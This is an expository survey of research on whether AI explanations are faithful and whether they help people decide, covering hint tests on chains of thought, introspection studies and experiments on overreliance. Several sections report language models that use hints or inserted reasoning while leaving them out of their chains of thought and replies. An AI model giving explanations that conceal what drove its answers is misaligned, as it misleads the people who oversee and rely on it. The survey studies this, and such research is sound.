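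Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer the causes of their choices from general beliefs about cause and effect, rather than observing them. Perhaps the best evidence came from 152 students who read part of a novel with or without two descriptive passages. The passages did not detectably change the text's emotional impact. Most students who had read them thought they had changed it, and students who had read a version without them predicted almost the same effect, so both groups were apparently relying on the same beliefs.

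Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The reasons people gave may sometimes have been real causes as well. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify the target of introspection.

A language model's rationale resembles these reports because it also draws on common beliefs about good reasons, which the model has learned from human writing. But the shoppers explained themselves after choosing, so the comparison fits rationales better than chains of thought, which come before the answer and can change it. Researchers can also check a model's explanation in ways they can't check a shopper's, by rerunning the model from exactly the same state with one word changed or by switching off part of it. Developers can also train a model to explain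 itself better.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The position of an answer option affects language models too. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position for new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the position in their chains of thought and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

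Later researchers made the influence more obvious by putting a hint into the question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint at a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
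4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

Reasoning models often write their chain of thought in one text and the reply to the user in another. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced a model whose weights are public:

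| | Reply mentions the hint | Reply omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint far more often in this study than in Anthropic's test. This may be partly because this study counted keywords, and a chain of thought can name the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. But someone who saw only the reply would have learned of the hint in a third of cases.

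A model's reply can also leave out a cause that appears in its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted sentences into a model's chain of thought, for example that it should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Such sentences changed the answers, but the models did not disclose their influence.

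### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought they collected from three small models counted as unfaithful. But a short text has to leave out most of a large computation, and what it includes may still be true and have influenced the answer.

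To measure that influence, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(without hint, original reasoning).

Suppose the hinted answer starts at 10 per cent. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 25 per cent, while using the new reasoning without the hint raises it to 50 per cent. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect 40. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

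This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the model's answer, but weaker evidence that it is a good explanation of the answer. A loan officer might hear that the manager wants a refusal, look for arguments against the applicant and be persuaded by them. Those arguments would have contributed to the refusal, but a letter containing only them would leave out why the officer looked for them.

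Zaman and Srivastava also asked each question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90 per cent of cases, but the other two did so in less than half. When the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts hardly raised the rate. An applicant normally gets only one explanation. The exact rates are uncertain because Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones.

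### Reasoning that the task requires

A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when a hint takes work to use. It chose mathematics problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

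The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured how well each model could work out a clue without written steps. It then examined 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 on clues for which the models needed such steps. Only three runs had a chain of thought that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

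That result is much better than those of the earlier hint tests, but METR also used a more relaxed standard. In one example METR invented, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the chain of thought attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then adds 7 to get 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because it contains the whole calculation, even though the idea didn't come from a dream. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues regularly.

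Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar divide in models' internal activity. They cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at different points. A small program called a probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity up to that point, while a second language model looked for an answer in the text alone. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe was already accurate near the start, long before the second model could find the answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved at more similar rates.

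Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates, which is 0 when the probe and the reader of the text improve equally fast. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on hard problems. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probe could generally find the answer earlier in larger models. More capable models may therefore need written reasoning for fewer questions, which would make that reasoning a less reliable record of how they reach their answers.

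Models can also settle on an action before they write out any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reasoning model would call on an outside tool, and could sometimes predict its decision before it had written any tokens. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the reasoning often justified the new decision.

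### Explanations that predict a model's behaviour

Hint tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead how much a reader learns from an explanation. In one of their tasks, a language model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If a₀ is the accuracy without it and a₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

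(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

the share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects on balance. If it raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped. The average score was highest for diabetes cases, at 43 per cent, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6 per cent. Less than half of the shortfall arose because models do not always give the same answer to the same question.

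Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. However, the explanations did not generally hide the use of gender. In predictions of people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age.

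This score measures how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, whereas the trace of 36 + 59 shows the steps the model took. The schoolbook account would score very well, since it correctly predicts the model's answer to any sum the model gets right, yet it describes steps the model never took. As with feature contributions, an explanation can be faithful in one sense but not another. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour, while an engineer who wants to know whether the model will fail on unusual sums needs one that describes its steps.

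### Tests of self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on average, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks, though the advantage is small.

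*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and changing the state must change the report. The model must not be able to infer the report from its own earlier output. The report must also be more than a direct translation of the state into words, so writing "love" because of an impulse to write "love" would not count.

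*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that two popular tests do not show that language models can introspect. In one, models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models must detect tampering with their internal activity. They could not reliably distinguish this from a manipulated input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual.

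*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, its reports changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the evidence for this privileged access to internal states as mixed. Even if a model can detect a change in its internal activity, it may be unable to explain why it refused a loan.

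### Training models to explain themselves

Training a model to give good explanations requires examples, but nobody has a set of explanations known to be true. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "pseudo-faithful" examples, which are more likely to pass tests of faithfulness than the model's original explanations.

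In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to report which parts of its input had influenced its answer. They made the training examples by changing parts of the input and recording whether the answer changed. When the examples described an earlier version of the model, or a different model that behaved similarly, the trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than the behaviour in the examples. When other training changed the model's behaviour at the same time, its explanations changed too, without new examples. This worked only while the examples still agreed reasonably well with what the model did.

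Such training can make a model's explanations more useful for predicting what it will do. But it gives the model no information about the steps between input and output, so it would not necessarily correct the model's account of how it adds 36 and 59.

### Hard problems and simple judgements

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone verifies it. They require the steps to be sound, to have caused the conclusion, and to include everything relevant that caused it. Actual chains fail all three requirements. In one, a model calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change, so the correction must have happened outside the text. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers on chains of thought still treat the chains as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers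 on medical AI.

METR prefers to treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A person doing long division on paper leaves a useful record, even if it omits why they took up the problem. This argument assumes that the model could not have done the work without the text, but not that the text is complete.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the text has to include at least some of the steps, and readers can learn from them how the model reached the answer. METR's relaxed standard counts this kind of information. The hint tests measure whether the text mentions influences such as a professor's opinion or the position of an option. These can influence an answer without any written steps, so their absence from the text is weak evidence that they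 played no part.

A loan refusal is usually closer to the second case. A capable model can weigh an applicant's income, debts and postcode without writing anything, so a letter that doesn't mention the postcode does not show that the model did not use it. The bank can test this by changing the postcode in the applicant's file and running the model again, preferably many times, since a single answer may depend on chance.

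## Whether explanations help people decide

Suppose an officer at the bank makes the final decision on each loan after seeing the model's advice and an explanation of it. Even if the explanation is faithful and easy to read, she may make worse decisions with it than without it. In many experiments since 2015, explanations changed what people thought of a model, or how often they followed it, without improving their decisions.

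### Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers have judged explanations by at least four outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others:

- **Understanding.** The officer can predict what the model will advise, or how its advice would change for a different applicant.
- **Trust.** She believes that the model is good at its job. Researchers usually measure this by asking.
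- **Appropriate reliance.** She follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.
- **Better decisions.** More of her final decisions are right.

The invented counts below show how trust can rise while decisions get worse. The officer decides on 100 applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them. Each cell shows the count without explanations before the arrow and the count with explanations after it.

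| | Advice is right (80) | Advice is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 68 → 72 | 6 → 14 |
| She rejects it | 12 → 8 | 14 → 6 |

Without explanations, she makes 68 + 14 = 82 right decisions, two more than the model would alone. With explanations, she follows the advice 86 times instead of 74, and would probably say she trusts the model more. But only 72 + 6 = 78 of her decisions are right, because her overreliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, has risen from 30 to 70 per cent.

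Higher accuracy can also be misleading, because a person can make more right decisions without getting any better at noticing the model's mistakes. Suppose the explanations had made her follow an extra 5 per cent of the right advice and an extra 5 per cent of the wrong advice. She would have followed four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, a net gain of three right decisions. An experiment should therefore compare the person using the model against both the model alone and the person alone.

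Following advice that turns out to be wrong can also be sensible. If the officer cannot tell which recommendations are mistaken, and the model is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanations

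Some explanations are meant to help people improve a model. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. It explains each prediction, and users correct the model by editing the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues wanted the explanations to be true and complete without overwhelming users, so they chose a simple model, naive Bayes, and started it with only ten words.

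The model combines the size of each folder with the probability of each word in it. For word w in folder c, that probability is

P(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F).

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is the number of imaginary extra occurrences added to F, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the model uses. EluciDebug draws the probability as a bar, and users change p by dragging it. Suppose the ten words occur 40 times in total in the hockey folder, and four of those are "Canadian". Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.10. If a user drags the bar until p is 16, the probability becomes 20/65, or about 0.31, so the model treats the word as much stronger evidence of hockey.

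Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to teach the program to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball. It started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people had the explanations and could edit them, while the other 37 could only label messages. The researchers scored the resulting classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false positives and misses. The classifiers averaged 0.85 in the group with explanations and 0.77 in the other group, although people with explanations labelled an average of 47 messages each and the others 182. People with explanations also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the classifier worked.

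But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations did better, at 0.94 compared with 0.87, because it had labelled many more messages. Explanations may therefore be a poor use of people's time where labelling is quick. The 52 per cent may also exaggerate the gain in understanding, since only the group with explanations could consult a display of important words during the test. That group had other extra tools too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

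### What a longer rule costs the reader

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had called in 2017 for tests of interpretability on people, were among the researchers who later ran one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people take to use sets of if-then rules. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

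Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments. After excluding those who failed the practice questions or took more than five minutes over an answer, they analysed 367 of the 900. The average extra time per answer was:

| Addition to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
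| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. Lines and terms had a statistically significant effect in only one, and repetition had no significant effect in either. By these figures, a model with ten lines takes only eight or nine seconds longer to use than one with two, so line count is a crude guide to how hard a model is to read.

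People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the combination had its own name. Experts can treat a familiar term as one item, but people have to look up a term that a program has just invented.

None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. But people took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer the "what if" questions than to make predictions, and they got more of them wrong. A bank that wants applicants to know what would have changed its decision should therefore tell them, even if its rules are public.

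### Apartment prices and a formula people could read

Hanna Wallach, who had spoken at the 2014 fairness workshop, later helped test whether readable models change what people do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight features or two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. All versions made nearly the same set of predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

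The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 had no model. The other 998 guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the predictions, so they understood the model better. They were also slightly more confident in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

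The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned that there was a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured the weight each person gave to its advice:

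weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $600,000 to $700,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 gives it a weight of 0.25. The weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the formula were as good as everyone else at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves.

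The fourth experiment tested that explanation on 800 people. Some of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse on the unusual apartments, but with it they did about as well as people who didn't see the formula. The formula had apparently drawn their attention away from the apartment.

The same formula had been useful to the researchers, who read it, noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms and chose the odd apartments accordingly. Doctors had found the asthma rule in a similar way, by studying a model before anyone used it. People who have to decide one case after another may not have the time or reason to study a model this way.

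### People and models of similar skill

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the models in those experiments were usually far more accurate than the participants. In one nutrition study, people alone were right 46 per cent of the time, the model alone 75 per cent, and people with the model 74 per cent. The explanations may have helped people judge the advice, or only persuaded them to accept it.

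Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone with a model saw its answer and its confidence, the probability it gave to that answer. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME rated most influential. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

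| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with the model's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

On all three tasks, people and the model together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. But showing people explanations did not help significantly more than showing them the model's confidence on any task. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, where most people could spot the model's mistakes unaided, explanations also helped a little when the model was wrong.

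Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the model's confidence. When confidence was low, the explanation also highlighted evidence for the other answer. People agreed with the model's low-confidence advice less often as a result, but they were no more accurate overall. In the beer task, 70 per cent of participants who saw highlights chosen by an expert found the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The expert's highlights did not lead to significantly better decisions either.

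### Hundreds of experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a follow-up restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results for this second analysis, and they will keep adding new studies.

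Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 70 per cent of people without it.

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
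| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments with generative AI also tested the AI alone.

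In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used models that were 73 per cent accurate on two different tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the model's help. In recognising fake hotel reviews, the model's help raised people's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, which was still lower than the model's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

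In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This is weaker evidence for explanations than the p-value suggests, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The gains could also come from people accepting more advice from an AI that is better than they are. The analysis does not report a similar benefit of explanations over whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

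### Language models and clinicians

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these models often present invented facts as confidently as true ones, which makes the errors hard to detect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes experiments in which explanations could increase people's reliance on language models and expressions of uncertainty could reduce it.

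*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), which studies fact-checking, reports that published results still conflict. It compares explanations that relate the evidence to the model's verdict on whether a claim is true with explanations that relate the evidence to the model's uncertainty. Explaining uncertainty may reduce overreliance by pointing readers to inconsistencies.

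Another idea is to let people question a system about its reasons. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more, or found its explanations more useful, were less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. People who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions, so decisions may improve with actual understanding but not with the feeling of it. These are correlations, however, and people who understand the features may also be more careful in general.

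Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers or other members of the public, who may behave differently from professionals. The 2026 meta-analysis found that online workers gain less from AI than other people do. Still, the few results for clinicians look similar to those for the public. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others in which very detailed explanations from a clinical program increased both trust and overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

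In a study listed by Bansal and colleagues, doctors predicted hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood, with an AUC of 0.66 alone and 0.78 with a model that explained its predictions. The model alone scored 0.81. In a study of sepsis treatment that Fok and Weld review, explanations did not make clinicians and the AI better together than either alone. These studies did not test language models, so they are weak evidence about the systems doctors use in 2026.

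### Why people agree more without deciding better

People often have no way to check the reasons in an explanation. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but the reader still has to judge whether the review is positive. Fok and Weld argue that such an explanation reassures readers when it matches what they already think, and that when it contradicts their view, they tend to explain the difference away. Similarly, the loan officer may be told that an applicant's debts counted most heavily, which can be a faithful account of the model whether or not she would have repaid.

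For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, in the same style as the arguments for the correct ones. Participants who received wrong advice therefore also received a plausible argument for it.

Many people also make little use of explanations. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the model's information and analysed 409 of the replies. Among those who had seen explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, and only 5 per cent mentioned doing so to check the model's reasoning. Some used the highlights to skim the review faster, which makes it easier to miss a negative ending.

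Forcing people to think can help them reject wrong advice, but it can also make them reject right advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which both happened when researchers used measures such as making people wait before they saw an explanation. People did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by asking users what they preferred might choose one of the worst.

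People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a model is competent. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality. People may also give a model the benefit of the doubt when they are unsure themselves. Bansal and colleagues found this mentioned in 13 per cent of the replies they analysed, and they compare it with findings in psychology that people assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. A low confidence score can raise that suspicion, which may be why confidence scores were as useful as explanations in their experiments.

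Order also matters, because someone who reads the advice before looking at the case may never form an independent opinion. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they saw the model first, but not when they had already written down their own estimates.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets people verify the answer. In their example, a program reports that a maze has a way out. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the program also draws the path, the person only has to check whether it crosses a wall. NP-complete problems are similar, because a solution can be very hard to find but is quick to check.

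Fok and Weld's review lists 29 experimental tasks. In 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and explanations did not produce complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together do better than either alone, in any of these. People and the AI did do better together in three of the 24, but they also did so without explanations. In the other five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, people could verify the answer and performance was complementary. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were known, and five tasks are not many.

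They conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to such decisions, which is awkward for much of explanation research. A drawn path is useful if it leads out of the maze, even if the program found the exit in some other way. They limit this claim to people deciding single cases with advice. Someone who wants to correct the model or challenge a refusal still needs to know what the model did.

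Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task and the risk of simply following the advice. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, effort costs points, and the advice is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that checking always exposes a mistake, after which the person solves the task alone. The expected results are:

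| Cost of solving | Cost of checking | Follow blindly | Solve alone | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 80 | 50 | 85 |
| 50 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 95 | 94 |

In the first row, for instance, the person loses 5 points by checking and, one time in five, another 50 by solving the task, so the average result is 100 − 5 − 10 = 85. When the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check, checking is the best choice. If checking is nearly as much work as the task, following the advice without checking is best. If the task is easy, people may as well do it themselves, and an explanation changes little.

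The results mostly fit this reasoning. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, 340 people saw either the advice alone or the advice with a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the advice was wrong. On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the path made no detectable difference to overreliance, but on 50 × 50 mazes it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect on the 25 × 25 mazes too.

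In their other studies, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, takes less work to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when people earned more for right answers. This supports the view that people follow wrong advice partly because checking is not worth the effort, and not only because explanations mislead them.

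Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A language model may give a wrong answer with no obvious flaw in the argument. A bank could make mistakes easier to spot by having the model cite the documents behind each factual statement, so that the officer can look them up. Fok and Weld note that a quoted passage from a trusted source can let people verify the answer to a factual question.

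Unlike a path through a maze, a prediction that an applicant will default cannot be verified on the day of the decision, even with an explanation. The officer can still check the facts behind it. If the explanation mentions a missed payment and the applicant's bank statement shows that she paid on time, the officer has found a good reason to reject the advice in only a few minutes.
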